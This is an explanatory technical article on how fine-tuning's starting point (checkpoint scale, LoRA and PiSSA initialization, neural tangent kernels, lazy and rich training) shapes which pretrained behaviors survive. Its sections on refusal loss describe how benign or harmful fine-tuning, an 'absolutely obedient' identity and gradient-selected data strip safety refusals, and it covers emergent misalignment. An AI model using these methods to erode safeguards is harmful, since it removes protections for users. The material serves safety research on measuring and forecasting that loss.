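# How the starting point of fine-tuning determines which pretrained behaviors survive

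## What fine-tuning starts from and what it means for a behavior to survive

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A large language model has typically been through two earlier stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In alignment training, the developer trains it on example conversations and on human judgments of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning, often done by a different company, then trains the model on material such as medical questions or computer code. The model begins fine-tuning with the grammar, facts and habits it learned in the earlier stages. How much of these it keeps depends on the new data and on the model's state when fine-tuning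 begins.

All of these stages rely on gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, the gradient gives the slope of that loss with respect to each weight, and each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as starting at the pretrained weights Φ₀ and following the gradient to new weights Φ₀ + ΔΦ. Nothing in that procedure refers to the old behaviors, so unless the new data happen to exercise them, they persist only where the training steps don't disturb them.

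A fine-tuning set rarely determines the final weights by itself. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts here, so from (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), and from (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both solutions output 2 on the training example, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5. Researchers call a training procedure's tendency to reach some fitting solutions rather than others implicit regularization. In this example, gradient descent reaches the fitting solution nearest to the starting point.

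The same thing happens at full scale. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the classifier added on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. On a harder set, which required noticing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Because the starting weights and the data order varied together, we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed to the spread.

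### Equal outputs, unequal training

The starting point is everything that is fixed before the first fine-tuning step. It includes the checkpoint, which is the saved weights of the trained model. The checkpoint also sets the relative scale of the layers, which can differ without changing the output. In a network of simple linear layers, for example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output the same. The starting point also includes the output layer, which practitioners often replace when the task has new labels. McCoy and colleagues, for instance, put a new classifier on top of BERT. Finally, many fine-tuning methods add new trainable matrices to the model, and the initial values chosen for them are part of the starting point too.

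These parts can have separate effects. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse a small linear network in which they set the absolute scale, the relative scale and the new output layer independently. In this network, the relative scale does not affect which solution pretraining reaches, but it changes which solution fine-tuning reaches later.

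Two numbers are enough to show how a hidden difference of scale matters. Let a model's output be f = uv, and compare the starts (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Both give f = 1. Now train toward a target y with the loss ½(f − y)². The slope of f with respect to u is v, and with respect to v it is u, so under very small steps

df/dt = −(f − y)(u² + v²).

The factor u² + v² is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With a target of 2 and a step size of 0.01, one step from (1, 1) leads to (1.01, 1.01), where the output is 1.0201. One step from (10, 0.1) leads to (10.001, 0.2), where the output is 2.0002, almost exactly the target.

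The two starts also end at different points. The quantity u² − v² stays constant under very small steps, so the balanced start ends with both numbers at about 1.414, while the unbalanced one ends near (10.0015, 0.2), with almost all of the learning in v. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) exactly solves the general version of this model, which has a vector of input weights in place of v. It shows that starts with the same product move along differently shaped surfaces, and that the conserved difference between the layers determines the shape. The factor u² + v² is also the simplest case of the neural tangent kernel, the basis of the predictions in the next section.

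### Adapters, residual weights and null spaces

Full fine-tuning of a very large model takes a lot of computing resources, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the common substitute. Hu and colleagues freeze a weight matrix W of size d × k and add a trainable product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the standard initialization, A is random and B is zero, so BA is zero and the model with its adapter behaves exactly like the checkpoint. A's gradient contains B as a factor, so it is also zero at the start, and the first training step changes only B.

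Other initializations make BA nonzero, which would change the model before training unless corrected. The usual correction is to freeze the residual weight, W − BA, instead of W, so that adding BA gives back W.

A common source of nonzero values is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts ordered by size. Each part reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output, with a strength called its singular value. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It stretches the input (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) as it is, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Its SVD is the sum of

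- a principal component with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and
- a minor component with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

*PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) puts the principal components of the weight matrix in the adapter and freezes the rest. Each of the adapter's two factors gets the square root of each singular value. In the example, A starts as roughly the row (1.22, 1.22), B starts as the same numbers in a column, and the minor component is the frozen residual weight.

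Splitting the matrix this way does not determine the scale of the factors, so a version of the uv example applies here. *PiSSA*'s adapter and one with unit-length factors along the same direction both leave the starting model intact, provided each has its own residual weight. For very small steps, however, the first update under *PiSSA* is three times as large in this example, because the singular value is 3. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) makes a more general comparison between *PiSSA* and a variant called OLoRA. As the learning rate approaches zero, *PiSSA*'s first change to the weights is at least σᵣ times as large as OLoRA's, where σᵣ is the smallest singular value that the adapter retains, so a larger step is guaranteed only if σᵣ exceeds 1.

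The null space of a set of inputs consists of the directions orthogonal to all of them. Suppose every input behind some old behavior is a multiple of (1, 1). The null space is then the line through (1, −1). A rank-one adapter with A = (1, −1) contributes nothing on those inputs, whatever B holds, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. This protects the old behavior only at the start of training. Training on a new input (1, 0) adds multiples of (1, 0) to A once B is nonzero. When A has reached (1.2, −1), the old input (1, 1) produces 0.2, which B maps to the output. A projector, a fixed matrix that removes the unwanted part of every update, would prevent this drift because, unlike an initialization, it applies throughout training.

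### The loss of refusals after harmless training

Much of the interest in whether aligned behavior survives fine-tuning comes from the work of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instruction data for one pass. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions they had written, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful-answer rate is the share that received a 5.

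| Model | Harmless fine-tuning data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples did far more damage, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 91.8%. The effect of harmless data was more puzzling, though, since nothing in Alpaca encourages answering dangerous questions. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their alignment, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness, but they could not tell from these rates which explanation was right.

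The effect persists in newer models, but unevenly. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Instruction-style data such as Alpaca caused most of the losses of refusal, while school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusal unchanged.

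### Measuring what survives

A behavior survives if it is still present after fine-tuning by some stated measure. The choice of measure matters because a model that has stopped refusing a request may still represent it as harmful, and a model that answers a factual question wrongly may still encode the fact.

Researchers usually measure a feature inside the network with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations. Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each aligned model, froze them, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the gap between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread within the groups, then divided by the same quantity in the aligned model. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the two groups as well as it did before fine-tuning. At the last token of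 the request, the results were between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

Retention was lower at the last token before the answer, where a chat model uses the request to produce its first word. With the frozen probe, models with weakened refusal retained a median of 0.38 of the separation there, against 0.87 in the others. A new probe trained on each fine-tuned model recovered 0.67 in the weakened group, so part of the apparent loss was information being rearranged. Neither kind of probe can show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The near-perfect retention at the request also depends partly on the test set. With requests from other sources, it fell to a median of 0.84 in models with weakened refusal.

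To find out whether a model still stores knowledge it no longer shows, an experimenter can use a recovery test, which retrains the model briefly and checks whether the old performance returns faster than fresh learning could explain. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. Their model learned invented biographies of 100,000 people, then how to answer questions about them, then facts about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during those first 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of training, so the model had kept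 the facts even though it had lost the ability to produce them when asked.

Zheng and colleagues report a similar rebound for safety. Ten training examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat an "absolutely obedient" identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because ten refusals might teach a capable model to refuse from scratch, whereas questions about one invented person cannot teach it the birthday of another. Training a model that has had no alignment training on the same ten refusals would settle whether they restore the behavior or teach it anew.

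Forgetting can also mix the two kinds of loss. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with similar biographies in which recall of old facts sometimes collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. The paper traces the collapse to a shift that moves all the old internal representations in the same direction, which hides the facts but preserves their positions relative to one another. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which erase the facts. A single accuracy measurement during training can't show which kind of loss has occurred.

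Visible behavior seems the easiest to measure, since one can send harmful requests and count the bad answers, but that count covers only refusal and varies between training runs. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a set of skills, including medical accuracy, that can degrade separately. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with five random seeds and used a judge model trained for the purpose to measure the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Cao and colleagues saw differences of up to 26 points between seeds. With LoRA, the seed normally sets both the random values of A and the order of the data, so comparing two starting points for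 the adapter with one seed each shows very little.

### When lost capability looks like lost safety

A safety score is based on the assumption that the model can still write a meaningful answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tested this assumption in June 2026 with four small models and 1,840 unsafe prompts. Their harmful-answer rate is the share of answers that their main judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, flags as unsafe. One fine-tuning set, ARC, contains school science questions with one-letter answers. The version of Qwen-8B that did best on ARC after LoRA training raised accuracy from 86.4% to 91.0%, but its harmful-answer rate also rose, from 6.8% to 35.8%.

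Some of the serious loss of alignment that the second pair of numbers seems to show comes from labelling errors. The Qwen models trained on ARC had overfitted to its format and often answered dangerous requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Task accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the task rewards one-letter answers. The error also complicates tests of safety-preserving adapters, because a method that only keeps the model coherent will lower the unsafe score.

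Broken output can also lower the measured rate of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues found that more passes over Alpaca did not keep raising this rate. They thought overfitting had probably made the models worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports its lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at the most random sampling setting, but cautions that incoherent text may be the reason. Cao and colleagues guard against this problem by labeling incoherent answers separately from refusals and compliance.

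Safety scores can disagree even when a model's answers are coherent, because the model can comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1B on Alpaca, the share of unsafe answers fell between the first and fifth passes, while the share of fulfilled requests rose overall. Llama-8B, fine-tuned on school mathematics, ended up safer than its starting checkpoint on one set of prompts and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a separate language model, alongside every safety score. For models that answer only with option letters after fine-tuning, they suggest rewriting the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions.

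## Predicting changes in behavior from gradients at the starting point

All the measurements above require an already fine-tuned model. A developer would rather know in advance which behaviors a training run will damage. The simplest theory for predicting the damage uses only the gradients at the starting checkpoint, which the developer can compute before training.

### The kernel between two prompts

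Let f(x; θ) be one output of a model with weights θ on a prompt x. For a harmful request, it could be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant answer, so that a positive value means refusal. Close to the checkpoint θ₀, the output is approximately linear in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. Now suppose the developer takes one training step of size η on another prompt, x′. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is ∇f(x′; θ₀) times ℓ′, the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The step therefore changes the weights by −ηℓ′∇f(x′; θ₀), and putting this change into the linear approximation gives

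Δf(x) ≈ −ηℓ′K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For the earlier model f = uv, which has no input, K is the factor u² + v².

Suppose a model has three weights, and the gradient is (1, 0, 1) for a training prompt and (0, 1, 0.1) for a protected prompt, whose answer should stay the same. The kernel of the training prompt with itself is 2, and the kernel between the two prompts is 0.1. A step that raises the training output by 1 therefore raises the protected output by 0.1/2 = 0.05. A step that lowers the training output by 1 lowers the protected output by 0.05, which would flip a refusal only if its margin was smaller than 0.05. But side effects add up, so twenty training prompts that each contribute −0.05 lower the margin by 1.

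If the kernel stays fixed during training and is zero between the protected prompt and every training prompt, no training step changes the protected output, so the behavior survives however long training lasts. A language model has an output for every possible token at every position, so the kernel between two prompts is a matrix, and the guarantee requires all its entries to be zero. The guarantee can fail even if the average training gradient is orthogonal to the average safety gradient, because positive and negative overlaps can cancel in an average.

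Researchers call training lazy when the kernel stays nearly fixed, and rich when the network's features change and the kernel changes with them. The null-space adapter described earlier, with A = (1, −1), shows why the assumption of a fixed kernel matters. Its output is B(A · x), so its slope is A · x with respect to B and Bx with respect to A. If B starts at zero, both slopes are zero for the old input (1, 1), and so is the kernel between that input and every training input. A fixed kernel would therefore leave the old output unchanged throughout training. But if one step on the input (1, 0) raises B to 0.5, the kernel between the two inputs becomes 0.25, even though A has not moved yet. Raising the training output by 1 would now raise the old one by about 0.2, so the prediction that the old output survives is correct only for the first step.

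### Why lazy training stays near the checkpoint

If the linear approximation is exact, gradient descent with squared loss and small steps reaches the solution nearest to the checkpoint that fits the training data, as it did in the earlier example with two weights. In the three-weight example, the changes (0.5, 0, 0.5), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all raise the training output by 1. Gradient descent moves only along training gradients, so it reaches (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while the other two have length 1. Any other solution adds a part orthogonal to every training gradient, which lengthens the change without improving the fit.

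Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, give the resulting change on a new input as a weighted sum of its kernels with the training inputs:

Δf(x) = Σₙ αₙK(x, xₙ), with α = K⁺(y − f₀).

Here y − f₀ is the vector of errors at the starting point, and K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. With the single training prompt above, α is 1/2 and the protected output changes by 0.05, as before.

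The nearest solution is not always the one that best preserves old behavior, because distance counts every weight equally and a behavior depends on particular directions in weight space. For example, the change (1, 0, 0) leaves the protected output exactly where it was, but gradient descent reaches a shorter solution instead.

Developers can also explicitly penalize distance from the starting point. L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights back toward the checkpoint, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them toward zero. In the example, with the loss ½(f − y)² and λ = 2, the training output rises by 0.5 instead of 1, which halves the rise in the protected output from 0.05 to 0.025. With several training prompts, the penalty can also change the direction of the update, because it most strongly suppresses the output changes that require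 the largest weight changes. L2-SP acts throughout training, so we can't attribute the behaviors it preserves to the starting point alone.

### Testing the approximation on small language tasks

The NTK was first a theory of extremely wide networks that start from random weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) extended it to pretrained models. The paper defines kernel behavior as training in which each step changes the output by about as much as the linear approximation predicts, and the gradients stay close to those at the checkpoint. It proves that both conditions hold in the infinite-width limit if the pretrained model already solves the new task in that limit and also meets technical conditions that keep the outputs finite and trainable. Intuitively, a model with little error left to correct needs only a small change.

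Prompts matter because they can turn a new task into one that resembles pretraining. For example, to classify a film review, one can append "It was" to it and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the next word. A new classifier with random weights can't meet the condition, because its first outputs are wrong however wide the pretrained network is.

Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters). They used 16 or 64 training examples per class and drew five random training sets for each task. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which fits the task using only the kernel at the checkpoint. Kernel regression came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks, and eight of these showed kernel behavior consistently. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, kernel regression reached 89.2% accuracy with 64 examples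 per class, against 89.7% for fine-tuning. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, it reached only 77.8%, against 93.2% for fine-tuning.

The criteria for kernel behavior were lenient. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2.0, so entries could change by more than their original size. Meeting these criteria may be enough to explain accuracy on a new task, but they are much weaker than the condition that guarantees a pretrained behavior survives, which is a kernel value that stays fixed at zero.

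Malladi and colleagues blame most failures on poor prompts. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and the prompts for two of the tasks put "Maybe" between two sentences, which made them ungrammatical. Removing prompts also widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning, from 3 percentage points to as much as 16 on some tasks. But prompts don't explain all the results. The kernel solved two tasks on which the pretrained model performed near chance, and did poorly on two others on which the model started well above chance. On a news classification task, the kernel performed well but fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, was not lazy, probably because the learning rate with the best accuracy was too large. Whether training is lazy therefore depends on choices beyond the starting point.

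Adam also changes the kernel. Early in training, with a small learning rate, it moves every weight by about the same amount in the direction that reduces the loss. Malladi and colleagues show that the kernel then becomes ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)), where x′ is the training prompt. Taking the sign can greatly enlarge a small overlap. Suppose the training gradient in the example is (1, 0.01, 1) instead of (1, 0, 1). Under plain gradient descent, raising the training output by 1 moves the protected output by about 0.055. Under the sign rule, the 0.01 counts as 1, so the protected output moves by about 0.55.

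The kernel may also explain why LoRA often works as well as full fine-tuning. When A is random and B is zero, the first gradient for B is a random projection of the gradient for the full weight matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products, so the kernel stays about the same as in full fine-tuning. (The paper's formal definition sets A to zero instead, but its proof sketch sets B to zero.) Malladi and colleagues consider the result meaningful only where full fine-tuning is lazy.

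The approximation gives less assurance about protected prompts. If two inputs to a layer are at right angles, their overlap is zero under full fine-tuning, but with a random A of rank 16 it is typically about a quarter of the product of their lengths. The two methods can therefore reach the same accuracy on the new task and still disturb different old behaviors.

### Linearization in 2026

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, make fine-tuning more linear by penalizing distance from the checkpoint, in the same form as L2-SP. In their experiments they apply the penalty selectively, only where a small move back toward the checkpoint would not raise the training loss. For a constant penalty they prove that

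‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2L‖f₀ − y‖(1 − e^(−λt))/λ,

where t is training time and L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. The last factor levels off at 1/λ, whereas without a penalty it grows in proportion to t. However, their bound on the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation contains the factor t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which keeps growing. The theorem therefore promises little about long runs.

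Despite the title, the main experiments use RoBERTa-base with LoRA adapters of rank 8. An appendix adds GPT-2 and OPT-125M, which are also small by current standards. The table shows results on SST-2 at one point in training. The gap is the distance between the fine-tuned and linearized models' outputs.

| Penalty λ | Distance from start | Gap to linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
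| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 0.369 | 2.635 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brings the fine-tuned model closer to the linear model, but a weak one has the opposite effect here. At λ = 0.1, the weights end up over a third closer to the checkpoint than with no penalty, yet the gap to the linear model is larger. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences, a penalty of λ = 50 reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.06 but also lowered accuracy by about five points.

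Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning will work. They use 32 training examples to compute its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. When they trained the same adapter matrices on four tasks, tasks with lower condition numbers always had higher accuracy, from CoLA (2,320 and 73.3%) to IMDb film reviews (9.6 and 89.5%). However, they compared only four tasks, and the condition number predicts accuracy much less well within a task. On Yelp reviews, two choices of layers had condition numbers of 274 and 4,167 but almost identical accuracies of 88.20% and 88.24%.

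The best measurements for a larger model come from Kowsher and Chen, who fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3-8B on yes-or-no questions. In every group of weights, the average change was less than 1.1% of the original weights' size. They also compared kernels before and after training, using a score that equals 1 when two kernels are identical up to scale. On the yes-or-no questions, the median score was 0.98 and none fell below 0.95. On a set of school science questions, the scores were lower, between 0.92 and 0.97, and nearly all of the change happened in the first pass over the data.

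This is good evidence that the model's representations changed little, but weaker evidence about old behavior. The kernels in this comparison are inner products of the model's internal activations, so they describe training a linear output on top of fixed features rather than training all the weights. The score also depends mostly on the largest entries in the kernel matrix. In the three-weight example, the matrix has 2 and 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.1 off the diagonal. If training raises the off-diagonal entries to 0.4, the side effect on the protected prompt quadruples, but the score is still 0.983.

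In a separate experiment, Kowsher and Chen found that LLaMA-3-8B does forget under ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the science questions raised accuracy on them from 44.5% to 72.8%, while accuracy on four other benchmarks fell by an average of 6.6 points. When they sent gradients through only ten token positions, accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by an average of only 0.1 points, and accuracy on the science questions still rose to 66.2%. On the yes-or-no questions, the weights moved less than 25% further under full fine-tuning than with ten positions. If the same is true of the science questions, the distance the weights moved from the checkpoint can't explain such a large difference in forgetting.

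A behavior can disappear even when the model's features barely change. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences that leave out some of its rules. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the old behavior, but the internal representations deteriorated only after much longer training.

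### Forecasting which facts and answers a model loses

*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) was an early attempt to predict which of a model's old answers will change, a different problem from predicting its accuracy on a new task. Jin and Ren corrected a model's mistakes one at a time and forecast which of its previously correct answers would become wrong.

One of their cases closely resembles the three-weight example. After they corrected FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods, the model wrongly judged that two questions about losing weight were not duplicates. The correction had lowered the scores of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 on the research-methods question, where neither word was a likely answer. About a tenth of this change carried over to the weight-loss questions, lowering the scores there by 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates" had led "not" by only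 0.07, so its larger drop flipped the answer.

Jin and Ren forecast such changes with a matrix form of the kernel ratio used above, K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′). As a baseline, they predicted that an answer would change if it had often changed after other corrections. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of forecasts that were right with the share of lost answers that were correctly forecast.

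| Model | Trained weights | Kernel forecast | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0-Large | output layer | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| BART0-Large | all | 43.3 | 55.8 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | output layer | 68.4 | 60.0 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | LoRA | 19.5 | 43.9 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | all | 12.7 | 48.4 |
| FLAN-T5-3B | output layer | 59.0 | 63.6 |
| FLAN-T5-3B | LoRA | 17.5 | 41.4 |

The kernel beat the baseline in two of the three cases where only the output layer was trainable, and did much worse than the baseline in all the others. Jin and Ren used the output layer's kernel throughout, because the true NTK for LoRA or full fine-tuning would have taken too much compute to calculate. Their results rule out this substitute but leave open how well the true NTK would have worked.

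*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct test. Su and Zhang protected 64 facts in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then taught the models new facts with LoRA for 40 or 80 steps. A protected fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor, and the fact counts as forgotten once its margin is negative. They recorded one training run, repeated it with small disturbances to the weights, and fitted a linear model of how each margin responds. On new disturbances, the predicted and measured changes in margin had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998.

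Even so, five predictions of forgetting that they registered in advance all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they used to validate the linear model. Better measurements near the start would not solve this. Su and Zhang prove that two smooth systems can agree near the starting point in their values, noise and derivatives up to any chosen order, and still have different probabilities of an event at the second step.

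They then tried a more modest question: if a fact survives one run, how likely is it to survive when the same training examples come in a different order? Let a be the distance between the fact's lowest margin in the first run and a boundary just above zero. Let R limit how far the margin could shift because its responses to disturbances change during training. If a′ = a − R is positive, the linear model's probability of crossing the boundary is at most

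exp(−a′² / (2(V + ca′/3))),

where V estimates the variance that builds up over the run and c is the largest possible effect of one step.

This bound held for the real models in all 112 conditions that Su and Zhang tested. In 34,256 trials, the models never forgot a fact that the bound gave less than a 5% chance of crossing. A simplified version that treats the responses as constant (R = 0) failed in 14 conditions. R was at least as large as a for every fact on which it failed, so the assumption of constant responses was doubtful for those facts.

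The reliable bound could certify only 23.8% of the facts that survived the first run, although most of the others were safe too. The measurements took as much compute as a median of 38 ordinary 40-step runs, and they require a complete training run, so the method cannot forecast survival from the starting point alone. The linear model also needs plain stochastic gradient descent, because with Adam the responses stopped being proportional to the disturbances after about ten steps.

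### Forecasting the loss of aligned behavior

Margins are easy to track for facts because each fact has a single right answer. For refusals, the evidence comes mostly from experiments that use gradients to select training data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues scored each harmless training example by the inner product of its gradient with those of harmful answers, minus its inner product with those of refusals to the same requests. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Gradients computed before fine-tuning therefore help predict which data will weaken refusals.

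A later experiment found a much smaller difference between selected and random data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on sets of 100 harmless examples. They chose some sets for strong conflict with the safety gradients, some for weak conflict and some at random. They then tested the models on the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had released, and a language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. The share of unsafe answers rose from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%, and all three kinds of set damaged refusals to a comparable degree. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict can cause the loss of refusals but is not necessary for it.

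This result is consistent with the prediction for a zero kernel, because even the least conflicting examples in an ordinary dataset can still overlap with safety behavior, and 100 small overlaps can add up. But it is evidence against assuming that the examples ranked lowest for conflict are safe.

Filtering on a larger scale has had some success. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of 939,343 training examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply. The method works at the level of whole datasets, though, and does not predict which individual refusals will survive.

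Reddy and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of the harmful answers. In this comparison, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. They computed these gradients in models that were already misaligned, so the result explains the misalignment after the fact.

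*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a true forecast, using the base model's internal representations instead of gradients. Test prompts closer to the center of the harmful training data in those representations tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of models and datasets. This predicts where harmful behavior will spread, which may not be the same as predicting which refusals harmless data will erase. To test the second prediction directly, one could compute the kernel at an aligned checkpoint between a harmless training set and each of several hundred harmful requests, then check whether the refusals with the largest overlaps and smallest margins are the ones that disappear.

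## How starting weights favor or discard inherited features

The predictions in the last section are reliable only while a model's features stay nearly fixed. To study training that changes the features, theorists often use the diagonal linear network, a model simple enough that they can solve its training from the first step to the last. In this model, the weights left by pretraining can make some features easier to use than others during fine-tuning.

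### From many features to few

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input feature xᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results. As a function of its inputs, it is no different from linear regression. The difference is that each coefficient combines weights from two layers:

β = w₊v₊ − w₋v₋.

The w's belong to the first layer and the v's to the second. The positive and negative copies let β start at zero without the weights being zero. If every weight were zero, every gradient would be zero and training would never begin.

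Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved the case in which the two layers share their weights, so that β = w₊² − w₋², and every weight starts at α. A single training example with input (2, 1) and target 2 is enough to show the effect of α. Many pairs of coefficients fit it, including (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4).

With very small steps, each positive weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input, so growth compounds. By the time the first feature's weight has grown 1,000-fold, the second's has grown only about 32-fold. Training from α = 0.001 therefore ends at coefficients of about (1.00, 0.001), and the network relies almost entirely on the first feature. Weights that start from α = 10 have to change by only about 0.2% to fit the example, so compounding hardly matters and training ends at (0.80, 0.40). Training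 from α = 0.1 ends at (0.95, 0.10).

Training is lazy from the large start and rich from the small one. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, in general, among solutions that fit the data, a very large α leads to the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (the ℓ2 solution), and a very small α leads to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 solution). The ℓ1 solution is usually sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero.

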